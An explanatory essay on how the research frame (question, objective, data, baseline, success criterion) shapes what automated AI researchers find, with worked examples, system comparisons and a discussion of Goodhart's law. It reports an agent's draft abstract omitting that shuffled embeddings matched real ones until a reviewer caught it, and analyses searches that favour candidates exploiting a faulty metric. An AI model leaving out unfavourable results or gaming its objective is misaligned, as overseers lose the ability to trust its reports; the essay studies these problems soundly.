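# Problem framing in automated science: how the choice of objective, data, baseline and success criterion decides what AI researchers can find

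## What a research frame is and who sets it

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments or proofs, and judges the results with little or no human help during the run. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes one that predates language models, a machine called Adam that did yeast genetics in the 2000s. Adam stored background knowledge and rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Most of today's systems use a large language model in place of Adam's logic. Many of them study machine learning itself, where an experiment is a program and requires no physical lab work.

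The cycle has hardly changed. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), a paper from the British funding agency ARIA, describes it as generating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, processing the results and repeating. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the steps for The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with university partners. In the system's simpler mode, a person gives it working code. The language model writes a batch of ideas for changing that code, rates each for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discards those too similar to papers it finds in a literature database. For each remaining idea, a coding assistant edits the code and runs up to five experiments of at most two hours each. The results go into a journal, which the model consults before the next experiment.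 At the end, the model writes a paper and an automated reviewer grades it.

Before the first pass through this cycle, somebody has to choose the problem, the metric to improve, the data to measure it on, the baseline to compare against, and the criterion for success. Together, these choices make up the research frame.

### The five parts

Write the frame as F = (Q, M, D, B, S), where

- Q is the area and question: what the system is to find out, and so what counts as an attempt at an answer;
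- M is the objective: the quantity the system tries to raise or lower;
- D is the dataset on which the system computes M;
- B is the baseline: the earlier method or result that a new one has to face;
- S is the success criterion: the test that decides whether a result is accepted as an answer.

Let C(F) be the set of candidates that the frame admits. A candidate might be a predictive model, a proof, a drug or a training recipe. The search looks for the winner

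w = argmax M(c, D), over all c in C(F)

and w becomes a finding if it passes S against B. (Where a lower number is better, as with an error rate, flip the sign.)

Real systems depart from this sketch. None of them tries every candidate in C(F), so their results depend heavily on how well they search. They also tend to use the baseline earlier than the formula suggests. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose critic program discards an idea early if it does much worse than the baseline on a small slice of the data. And Q is rarely the only limit on C(F), since a system that may edit only one particular program is also limited to what that program can do.

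The sketch is still good enough to separate two kinds of failure. A poor search misses the best candidate in C(F), and more computing or a better model will help. A framing error is a fault in F itself, and even a perfect search cannot fix it, because the right answer was not among the candidates, or M ranked it low, or S did not distinguish it from a wrong one.

### One search, six findings

For example, a hospital might want to know which patients will return within 30 days of going home. The numbers that follow are made up.

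In the hospital's initial frame, the question is which patients will return. Performance is measured on 100 pairs of patients, one who came back and one who did not, by counting how often the model assigns the higher risk to the one who came back. Statisticians call this the area under the curve and report it on a scale from 0 to 1. The data are five years of records from a large city hospital, and the baseline is a checklist that nurses fill in at discharge. To succeed, a model must beat the checklist by at least three points. The automated researcher tries four candidate models.

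| Candidate | Correct pairs per 100, city hospital | Patients who returned, out of the 100 with the highest predicted risk, city hospital | Correct pairs per 100, rural hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on age, past admissions and length of stay | 71 | 31 | 70 |
| Decision trees on the full medical record | 76 | 34 | 64 |
| Language model reading the discharge notes | 74 | 38 | 61 |
| Regression on hospital practice only (hour and day of discharge, staffing, pharmacist's visit) | 72 | 29 | 66 |
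| Nurses' checklist (the baseline) | 68 | 27 | 65 |

The decision trees win with 76, eight points clear of the checklist, and the hospital announces that the full medical record forecasts readmission.

If Q becomes "What does the hospital itself do that goes along with patients coming back?", only the model of hospital practice qualifies as an answer. It scores 72, which clears the bar, and the finding is about people sent home on a Friday evening without seeing a pharmacist. That finding concerns the hospital rather than the patients, although the records, the score and the bar are the same as before.

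M could instead be the number of patients who return among the 100 at the top of the list, because the hospital has one follow-up nurse, who can visit 100 patients. The language model then wins, 38 to the checklist's 27, and the finding is that the useful signal is in the doctors' free text. If D is changed to the records of a rural hospital, the regression on three plain facts wins with 70, and the decision trees drop below the checklist, perhaps because they had learned ward codes that exist only in the city. The finding is then that elaborate models are a waste of money.

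Changing the baseline, B, still leaves the trees with the highest score. But if the hospital's statisticians already have a model that scores 74, the trees beat it by only two points, which is less than the success criterion requires, so there is no finding. Changing the success criterion, S, has a similar effect. Suppose success means that nurse visits guided by the winning model keep more patients at home than visits guided by the checklist. The trees pick out the sickest patients, who come back whatever the nurse does, so the trial shows no difference and the hospital concludes that better forecasts do not prevent readmissions.

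The six frames would give the hospital's press office six different statements to write. Nobody made a mistake, in the sense that rerunning the code would give the same numbers. Q, M and D changed which candidate ranked first, while B and S changed what the hospital could say about that candidate.

Something very like the last case has happened with real systems. Nam and colleagues compared their system, ScientistTwo, with AutoSOTA, which edits a published codebase until it reaches one target number. On a paper about medical time series, AutoSOTA widened the model, added a standard training trick called label smoothing, and reported 4.45% better accuracy. ScientistTwo found much the same change, and its variant beat the published method on five of six measures. Its critic program then rejected the variant because the gain came from generic training tricks, not from the new mechanism the variant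 was meant to test. Nam and colleagues say the two systems differ on what counts as a success. Much the same change was an improvement under AutoSOTA's S but not under ScientistTwo's.

### Older names for the difficulty

Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, wrote about "ill-structured" problems in 1973, well before anyone tried to automate problem framing. A well-structured problem, such as proving a theorem in a fixed logic, has a definite test for a solution and a clear space of moves to search. Designing a house has neither, because the client does not fully know what she wants and the architect finds out what the problem is while drawing. Simon thought the boundary between the two kinds was blurry, and that people handle ill-structured problems by carving out well-structured pieces and solving those. In the notation above, a well-structured problem has F already filled in. Psychologists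 who study creativity call filling it in "problem finding", to distinguish it from problem solving.

In statistics, an error of the first kind is seeing an effect that isn't there, and an error of the second kind is missing one that is. In 1957 Allyn Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed an error of the third kind, which is giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham broadened the definition in 1974 to include choosing the wrong representation of a problem. More data will reduce the first two kinds of error but not the third, because every calculation starts from a question already chosen. A hospital makes the third kind of error if it wants fewer readmissions but buys a model that only forecasts them, however accurately.

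*Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) distinguishes an "easy" problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is optimising within a specification that scientists have written in advance: the input, the output, a way of comparing the output with the truth, and a large dataset. It is easy only by comparison, since predicting the shapes of proteins took enormous engineering. The hard problem is coming up with the specification. Battleday and Gershman describe great scientists as mostly "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems".

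A program called STAHLp in a sense rediscovered oxygen. Its makers gave it two premises. One was the old theory that mercury consists of mercury-calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire. The other was Joseph Priestley's observation that mercury-calx yields mercury and a colourless gas. The program detected that the two premises together were circular, searched for the smallest change that would fix this, and added the gas to the first premise. But most continental chemists of the 1770s did not think air could enter into chemical combinations, so they could not have accepted this answer. Lavoisier first had to change what counted as chemistry. STAHLp started with that change already made, and with two helpful premises selected from many contradictory ones.

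Simon would have objected that discovery is search through hypotheses, and that it has a logic. Battleday and Gershman reply that he described a logic of problem solving, which begins once there is a problem statement and a vocabulary. I think they are right about STAHLp.

People made the AlphaFold2 breakthrough possible by reframing the protein-folding problem. The original problem was to explain the physical process by which a chain of amino acids folds. AlphaFold2's makers instead tried to predict only the final shape, which let them use a large amount of sequence data that contains little information about how folding happens. As a result, AlphaFold2 doesn't explain how proteins fold, and it does worse on molecules without well-studied relatives, such as antibodies.

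In 2024 Battleday and Gershman wrote that only humans solve the hard problem of science, formulating the research question, though they allowed that The AI Scientist was arguably the first artificial system to address it. The claim that only humans solve it is now dated. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) set the area in a sentence or two and left the rest to a coding agent. Over five consecutive runs the agent wrote 77 candidate questions, chose one per run, and carried each through to a paper that AI reviewers placed at or near workshop level. The results were modest, but the agent did form the questions. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which is about AI-assisted work in information theory, distinguishes three degrees of AI involvement: human-formulated problems; AI-refined problems, where the system changes the direction of a question somebody else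 supplied; and AI-originated problems, where the system starts from broad guidance and must argue for the question's importance before, not after, anyone selects it.

Handing over Q does not remove the frame, though. Fujimura's instructions contained six checks for each question and seven axes for scoring it, and a person approved them all. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) makes the same point about M: a system can optimise its own objective, but only against some further objective, so the difficulty of specifying an objective well reappears one level up.

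### What people supply to five systems

The five systems in the table below are among the best known, and they differ a good deal in who fills in F in practice.

The AI Scientist has two modes, and in the first a person supplies the code template. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) removed the template and describes dependence on such templates as the main limitation of the first version. Google's AI co-scientist began as a tool for generating hypotheses for laboratory scientists. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in one study of liver fibrosis, the scarring seen in chronic liver disease, the scientists gave it a single prompt about epigenomic mechanisms (chemical marks that switch genes on and off). Edison Scientific's Kosmos takes a dataset and an open-ended goal, then alternates for hours between analysing the data and reading the literature.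 Fujimura classes it as a system for data-driven discovery.

Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in AI safety, a score to raise, a workspace each, and a shared forum and storage. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the gap between a weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a training method closes. The online outlet Claw Times reports that the comparison was with four methods from earlier papers, which human researchers had spent seven days tuning. ScientistTwo takes its problems from 107 papers already accepted at leading machine-learning conferences.

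| System | Area and question (Q) | Objective (M) | Dataset (D) | Baseline (B) | Success criterion (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template mode | A subfield and a starting program; the system picks the question | Whatever the template measures, such as loss | The template's datasets and no others | The template's own results, already computed | An automated reviewer with a conference's guidelines |
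| Google's AI co-scientist | A research goal in plain language | No single outside number; the system ranks its hypotheses against each other | No fixed dataset; the published literature | None fixed in advance | The scientists' own laboratory tests |
| Kosmos | An open-ended goal in words | No number | One dataset from the user | None fixed in advance | Scientists check the claims in its report |
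| Automated Alignment Researchers | One problem: training a strong model under a weak teacher | PGR | Training data and a held-out test set | Four existing methods, tuned by people | PGR on the held-out test |
| ScientistTwo | The problem of a published paper | The paper's measures | The paper's benchmarks | The paper's method | Beat the published result, trace the gain to the new idea, pass automated review |

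In every row, people supply Q, at least in outline. The rest of the division of work depends on whether M is a number. When M is a number, people do most of their framing before the run, and the system can then repeat the loop thousands of times without them. When the goal is in words, people do much of their work afterwards, at the laboratory bench or reading a report. This second arrangement is slower, but it gives someone a chance to notice that the question was flawed.

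Who sets each part of the frame also changes over time. In the template-free mode of The AI Scientist, people provide a broad theme and a list of ten example datasets, and the model defines its own measures right after it has the idea. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a later Anthropic project in which agents propose the training data as well as the methods, but are still scored on public benchmarks for safety. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected the co-scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor, so some of the testing now happens inside the loop.

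Choosing which outputs to show is a kind of framing that doesn't fit neatly in any column. When the template-free AI Scientist produced papers for a conference workshop, its developers selected the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers. Yamada and colleagues disclose this and add that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, but among others and at greater cost. Although that is true of the papers, the filtering still affects the impression they leave, because readers see only what was selected. Fujimura treats this selection as a separate decision, on a level with setting the area and choosing the question. In the notation used here, it is a second S, which people apply by hand.

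People aren't entirely free in how they set the frame either. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI methods all need a loss, a reward or some other number to work on, and that this draws scientists towards problems they can quantify. Its running example is the search for solid electrolytes for batteries, where it argues that someone should ask which bottleneck matters most before turning to AI. If that is right, the tool's requirements influence the choice of the question, Q, before anyone uses the tool.

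### Why the frame is easy to miss

Little of this is secret. It just sits in places where few readers look.

In the template mode of The AI Scientist, one sentence of the idea-generation prompt fixes D: "you will not have access to any additional resources or datasets". In the example template, which trains a small image-style generator on points in the plane, one line of Python lists the four datasets (circle, dino, line and moons). After the training and evaluation code, the program collects the four quantities that can serve as M, including training time and loss. Another prompt contains the baseline results and an instruction not to rerun them. Together, perhaps a dozen lines set most of the frame. The article's abstract instead describes the search, in which the system creates ideas, writes code and runs experiments.

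According to its abstract, ScientistTwo similarly takes "an initial problem as input" and works from there without human intervention. The experiments section explains that the problems come as the specifications and codebases of accepted papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which looks at the system from outside, emphasizes that ScientistTwo's tasks come with datasets and programs that score results automatically. Somebody had already turned each of the 107 problems into a well-structured one, and the work had passed peer review.

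None of this is dishonest, since a methods paper is about the method, and human scientists don't usually explain why they picked their baseline either. But it makes framing errors hard to find in the finished paper. Fujimura cites Luo and colleagues, who found that ill-chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and after-the-fact selection are far easier to detect from a system's logs and code than from the paper alone.

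Two of the 2026 projects try to make the frame visible. *FirstResearch* (2026) has the system fill in a "Research Question Certificate", a structured record of how it derived a question, which people or programs can inspect and reject before any experiment runs. Fujimura had the agent commit its plans before the experiments that used them, and released the instructions along with the papers. The records also show that Fujimura decided to count the pilot run only after seeing three of the later results, which the paper reports as a departure from the original plan. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no public release of ScientistTwo, so outsiders can't yet check that system in the same way.

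## How the wording of the research area steers the questions asked

Fujimura gave the research agent about 7,300 words of instructions, plus a 2,400-word procedure for forming a question. One or two sentences of this text set the research area. Fujimura rewrote the instructions while developing the system over 13 trial runs, and the topic shifted most when the sentences setting the research area changed.

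### From an area to a question

A run involves one person and four agents. The person approves the instructions and supplies access to the models. A management agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, starts the session and restarts it after usage limits, but gives no research advice. The research agent, running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, chooses the question, does the study and writes the paper, on one laptop and within 12 hours. A critic, running OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, comments once on the five leading candidate questions without seeing the research agent's scores. A reviewer, also running Claude Opus 5.5, reruns the finished study from its records, and the research agent has two hours to respond.

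The research agent first writes down the first three questions it thinks of. It may keep them, but none can score above 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. Next it lists at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and describes each as a capability without naming the product. For each capability, it looks for a field outside computer science where somebody couldn't make a judgment because they lacked that capability. From these pairings it writes at least twelve questions, with no more than a third from any one technology or field.

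Each question then faces six checks:

- Could the study do without the new technology?
- Has someone already applied it to this problem?
- Does the answer simply follow from the definitions or from how the data arose?
- Is there public ground truth to check the AI's judgments against?
- Can the agent get hold of the technology or its outputs?
- Which decision would each possible answer change?

The agent scores the candidate questions on seven axes, considers the critic's feedback, and picks the question with the highest total on five of the axes, leaving out feasibility and strength of verification. Nothing enforces this procedure, since the agent grades its own questions and records its own reasons.

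### Thirteen trial runs

Most of that procedure was added later. The table shows how the area setting changed during development and what the agent wrote in response.

| Run | Research model | What the instructions said about the area | What the candidate questions were about | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-6-sol | Nothing | Mathematics, 2 of 2 | A birthday problem in probability |
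| 2 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science | Computer systems, 2 of 2 | Caches |
| 3 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; change someone's judgment | Mixed | Tracking on Japanese local-government websites |
| 4 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; "AI-era problems" welcome | AI or AI tools, 9 of 16 | Errors in coding agents' edit tools |
| 5 | GPT-6 | Same as run 4 | AI tools, 8 of 11 | Cost of engines that force structured output |
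| 6 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; readers are future research agents | AI behaviour or research practice, 16 of 19 | Whether agents check less when results suit them |
| 7 | Opus 5.5 | Same as run 6 | AI behaviour or research practice, 15 of 18 | Checks on benchmark values in papers |
| 8 | gpt-6.1-sol | Same as run 6 | AI behaviour or research practice, 4 of 15 | Reusing archives of learning curves |
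| 9 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science; readers are people in the field | Computer systems, 11 of 15 | Document retrieval |
| 10 | gpt-6.1-sol | Same as run 9 | Computer systems, 9 of 15 | Workflow caches |
| 11 | gpt-6.1-sol | No field; a hint about societal problems | Societal problems, 14 of 15 | PFAS in drinking water |
| 12 | gpt-6.1-sol | Same hint; start from recent technologies | Societal problems, 15 of 17 | Forecasts from wastewater |
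| 13 | Opus 5.5 | Same as run 12 | Societal problems, 15 of 15 | Translating Japan's weather warnings |

The biggest change came between runs 10 and 11, which used the same model in the same environment. For run 11, Fujimura removed the research field and added a sentence inviting themes such as "discovering societal problems using open data". Fourteen of the 15 candidates were then about water, energy, food, health and similar topics, and none matched a candidate from the two previous runs. The topic of the study changed from caches to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

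Fujimura rejects the reading that run 11 shows what an agent does without restrictions. The agent was given a different area, and no run removed the field without also adding the hint. Describing the change as a "single sentence" is also a slight simplification, because the same version named new readers and told the agent not to take its topics from the run's resource limits. The instruction about resource limits was a response to run 10, in which the agent was working under a storage limit and seven of its 15 candidates dealt with compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. It seems to have taken its research topics from its own working conditions, which is one way agents narrow a task without being asked to.

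Fujimura calls all this observation, not controlled comparison. Most wordings were run only once, the model and other instructions often changed as well, and Fujimura sorted the candidates into classes. The 15 questions from one session are also not independent data points. A change from no societal questions to 14 of 15 is still hard to attribute to chance, but the drop from four questions about AI and research practice in run 8 to none in run 9 could easily be noise.

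### What the agent did inside a fixed area

For the evaluation Fujimura translated the instructions from Japanese into English and froze them. The area was a new technology applied to a societal problem. The five runs chose these questions:

- whether satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of how a patch of land looks over a year, can screen for changes in tree cover;
- what published forecast summaries reveal about the chance of several places overheating together;
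- how to revisit sample sites in order to track crop diversity in Switzerland;
- how to place training points so that a map recovers small wetlands;
- whether satellite embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water patterns.

Four of the five use satellite embeddings. In every run, the agent's list of technologies included AlphaEarth, a set of such embeddings, and the weather model GenCast, and its first "obvious" question was about heat. The agent had instructions not to read the folders of earlier runs, so the repetition probably came from the model and the procedure, though no access control enforced those instructions.

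Fujimura blames both. The checks require a recent technology with public outputs and public ground truth, and few technologies qualify. In one run, the second-highest-scoring candidate question was whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, but the agent dropped it because it could not get the model or its outputs.

The critic made 119 points over the five runs, and the agent accepted 89 of them at least in part. None changed which question the agent chose. That was to be expected, since the instructions barred the agent from basing its choice on the critic's rankings or new topics. But the critic did change how the agent tested its question, altering the objective, dataset and baseline in the research frame. In the Swiss study, the agent had meant to calibrate and validate against the same classified map, which would have hidden errors in the map. After the critique, it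 used farmers' crop declarations. In the last wetland study, it moved to a stronger baseline built from terrain, surface water and drainage.

The reviewer also found that shuffled embeddings had changed the wetland study's results as much as the real ones, and that the draft's abstract had left this out. The agent withdrew the claim. Two outside AI reviewers later gave the five research questions average ratings of 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly guess the main answer from how the agent had set up the study. Only AI models have evaluated these papers so far, but their reviews suggest that the main weakness was the choice of question and that the execution was mostly sound.

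### The same narrowing across 219,655 ideas

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for this kind of convergence on a much larger scale. They defined 155 research areas in 12 fields by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. They repeatedly drew five related "seed" papers from each area and asked agents for a new research idea (a question and a method). They used five language models and five frameworks, ranging from a single prompt to a tournament between hypotheses. Of 232,800 attempts, 219,655 produced a usable idea. Every framework's prompt included a request for novelty, and all but the single prompt let the agent search for more papers, but only ones available at the time of the seed papers.

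To compare ideas, they used a program that turns each text into a vector, so that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. Write eᵢ for the vector of idea i, and s for the average of the five seed papers' vectors. Then

breadth = the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over pairs of ideas in the same area

distance from the seeds = 1 − cos(eᵢ, s)

Breadth measures how much the ideas differ from one another, and distance measures how far an idea is from its starting papers. A third measure is the share of a field's most frequent keywords in the following year that the ideas cover. A fourth estimates impact from the citations of the 20 human-written papers nearest to each idea.

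| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within an area | 0.554 | 0.599 (seed papers) |
| Distance from the seeds | 0.322 | 0.410 (later papers citing a seed) |
| Next year's frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% (later papers citing a seed) |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 (later papers citing a seed) |

The AI ideas were more alike, stayed closer to their starting points, matched less of the next year's research and were in less-cited areas. In mathematics, however, the AI ideas were not narrower, and the difference in citations was not significant.

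The citation score is the least reliable of these results. For human papers, it predicts real citations only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.155), and the overall AI figure of 0.387 is lower than the figure for any of the five frameworks, so it can't be a plain average of them. The distance comparison is also uncertain, because a later paper may cite a seed in passing while working on something else. And one language model writes in a more uniform style than hundreds of human authors, which may make its vectors more similar regardless of content.

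Tang and Yang found that the agents mostly kept the seed papers' questions and changed the methods. They had a language model split each idea into its question and its methods, and compare both with the seed papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method. Sociology and business produced more new questions than the natural sciences did.

Stronger wording did not fix the narrowness either. Agent Laboratory, one of the frameworks, prompts its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the furthest from the seeds of any framework's, at 0.382, but also the most similar to each other, at 0.541. The frameworks differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to the prompt. Among the models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched human papers on the citation score, and its ideas were the narrowest. The other four are much smaller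 open-weight models, so the study provides little evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 would do.

### The frame or the model's habits?

The narrowing could come from how humans framed the task. Tang and Yang gave each agent five related papers, and a combination of five papers tends to fall near the middle of the research area. Averages vary less than single papers do, so an agent that blended the five would look narrow even if it had no bias towards particular topics. The other explanation is that models do have such a bias and return to the same topics regardless of what the framing allows. Telling these explanations apart requires varying the framing while holding the model fixed, or the reverse.

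*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Averroes Labs in which 120 agents were each free to choose an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped about as much as if each had picked at random from 60 equally likely projects. With a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects for the same agents rose to about 890. This figure can exceed the number of agents because it describes how likely two agents are to choose the same project. With N equally likely projects, that probability is 1/N, so the 7,140 pairs among 120 agents would give about 119 matches when N is 60 and about 8 when N is 890.

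To draw a research question, the agent splits its field into five to ten options, writes two or three example projects under each, and weights each option by how much promising work it contains. It must then run code to pick one option at random using these weights, because language models are bad at making random choices on their own. The agent splits the chosen option in the same way and repeats the process until it reaches a single question it could test with a first experiment.

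The research area was the same with and without the draw, and the agents supplied the options and weights themselves. The framing therefore allowed far more projects than the agents had been choosing, and the agents could name them. Listing options and then taking the favourite did not clearly help. Agents still crowded onto the same projects because each took the one it judged best, and many judged alike. This is the best evidence that habit narrows the search by itself.

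The draw has limits as a remedy. It sometimes assigns an agent a project that the agent rates below its first choice, and Averroes Labs could not measure how much is lost as a result. It also can't select a project that no agent thinks of, and it doesn't apply when somebody has already assigned the question, as in most of the systems described so far.

Experiments that vary only the wording suggest that it affects what agents do. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, changed a prompt so that agents proposed less varied ideas, and the agents' scores fell. Averroes Labs also saw an effect of wording while testing how to get agents to read its advice. None of 16 OpenAI agents used the random draw when told to look for research advice in general, but 10 of 16 did when told to look for advice for AI agents.

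Fujimura's development runs provide a rough test of both explanations, because the research model changed three times while the area setting stayed the same. Between runs 7 and 8, which both named future research agents as the readers, the switch from Opus 5.5 to gpt-6.1-sol cut the share of questions about AI and research practice from 15 of 18 to 4 of 15. This shift was as large as most of those that followed a change of wording. After the opposite switch, between runs 12 and 13, nearly every question was still about society. Both models had instructions in Japanese, but 14 of Opus's 15 questions used Japanese institutions and data, while none of gpt-6.1-sol's did. In runs 4 and 5, both models wrote mostly about AI and its tools, but GPT-6 wrote only about the tools.

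An explicit research area seems to override a model's preferences, while a softer cue, such as who will read the paper, influences some models but barely affects others. The model's habits determine whatever the instructions leave open. Using several models may not help much. In Tang and Yang's data, the breadth between ideas from different models was 0.570, still below the 0.599 for human papers. More human guidance does not always help either, at least on a narrow task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that starting agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

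Separating the effect of the wording from the model's own habits would require many runs for every combination of model and wording, including the no-hint condition that Fujimura names as untested. Running more agents is not enough. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server and reviewed each other's work. The agents were better at finding mistakes than at having new ideas. But people set the research topics, and most experiments dealt with small language models and had results that others could check by running code, so the effects of wording and habit can't be separated there either.

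### Who framed the search for a new enzyme?

In September 2026, there was a public dispute over who had framed a search by AI agents. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that agents had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The new system has repeats similar to those of CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, which researchers first noticed as a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

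*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's team wrote one research brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to review. The announced system came from a side path, when an agent reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic's scientists later confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but the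 system's function is still unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an Irish Times article that first ran in The New York Times.

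If that is right, it rules out the obvious routes by which the Copenhagen work could have leaked. It does not address Mestre's favoured explanation, that a scientist who knew the field could have steered the search in a promising direction without seeing his team's conversations. Even on Anthropic's account, people chose the class of enzyme and the database, which is a good deal of Q and all of D. The agent's contribution was to notice the repeats and decide they were worth pursuing. Two groups can also find the same thing independently, particularly if they search for the same sort of enzyme.

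"Without human input" describes only the 21.5 hours of the run, not the writing of the brief or any earlier attempts that shaped it. Fujimura's five evaluation runs also received no research advice, but they came after 13 development runs had shown which instructions produced which kinds of question. The full brief and its earlier drafts would therefore do more to settle Mestre's doubt than the session logs alone.

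### Where the problems come from in information theory

In mathematics it is easier to tell who posed a question, because a conjecture usually has a date and an author. *From Formulation to Articulation* examines where AI contributed to about twenty recent results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. None of its case studies establishes that an AI originated the research problem. Several concern conjectures that people had posed years earlier, such as the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, for which the survey covers several separate AI-assisted proofs. In other cases a researcher chose the problem. For the capacity of the binary deletion channel, which loses bits at random, agents developed the arguments, ran the numerical checks and drafted the paper, but the human author posed the question and steered the work.

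A problem earns the survey's top grade, AI-originated, only if the system makes a substantive case for it before anyone selects it. The enzyme search, as Anthropic describes it, would probably earn the middle grade, AI-refined, because people set the objective and an agent found a more specific question while pursuing it.

The absence of AI-originated problems from the survey is weaker evidence than it may seem. Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan, who wrote the survey, found their cases through an AI-assisted search of preprints posted before 25 October 2026, added two manuscripts from OpenAI, and call the selection illustrative. They relied on public disclosures, many of which give too little detail to show how the researchers and the model worked together, and they marked some classifications as inferences. One of the papers they classify is Tian's own. If an AI suggested a question in an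 unpublished conversation, the survey would not show it. Researchers in fields with famous open conjectures also have an obvious reason to bring their own problems.

Fujimura's runs are more likely to contain an AI-originated problem, because the agent recorded its case for each question's novelty and impact before choosing one. But the agent had to give only a one-line reason for each score, which may fall short of the substantive account that Tian and Narayanan require.

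## The objective: what happens when agents raise the number they are given

Once someone has settled the question, an automated researcher needs a number to raise, the M of the research frame. This number is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about, which may take years to observe or be unobservable. People choose a proxy because it usually rises with its target over the range they have already seen, but a search through thousands of candidates can go well outside that range.

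### How a proxy comes apart from its target

This difficulty is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states the law in its usual form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How badly the measure fails depends on how hard someone searches for ways to raise it.

In a made-up example, 999 of every 1,000 candidate methods have a score equal to their true value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. The remaining one scores 15 because it exploits a fault in the measure, but it does harm, and its true value is −5. A searcher tries some number of candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

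| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one exploits the fault | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 13.2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 15.0 | −5.0 |

Trying ten candidates is much better than trying one. As the search grows beyond ten, the score keeps rising while the true value falls, and a search through 10,000 candidates almost always returns the harmful method. The measure was exactly right for 99.9% of candidates at every search size.

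More generally, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the effect of searching harder, meaning that the top-scoring fraction of candidates kept shrinks towards zero. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, more search keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between M and G among the surviving candidates drops to zero, and more search is useless. When extreme errors are still more common, the correlation turns negative and more search does harm. This happens in the example above because true values stop at 10 while the rare error is 20.

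How the error is related to the true value also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case where large errors are common and the winner's true value falls towards zero under strong search. Surprisingly, the true value falls faster when extreme errors are rarer.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that some proxy will improve on the present state of affairs if the agent is constrained enough, however little information people give about what they want. It also proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless people put an astronomical number of bits into specifying the proxy. These results suggest stopping the search early, but nobody running a real search can see the last column of the table, so they don't know when to stop.

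### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

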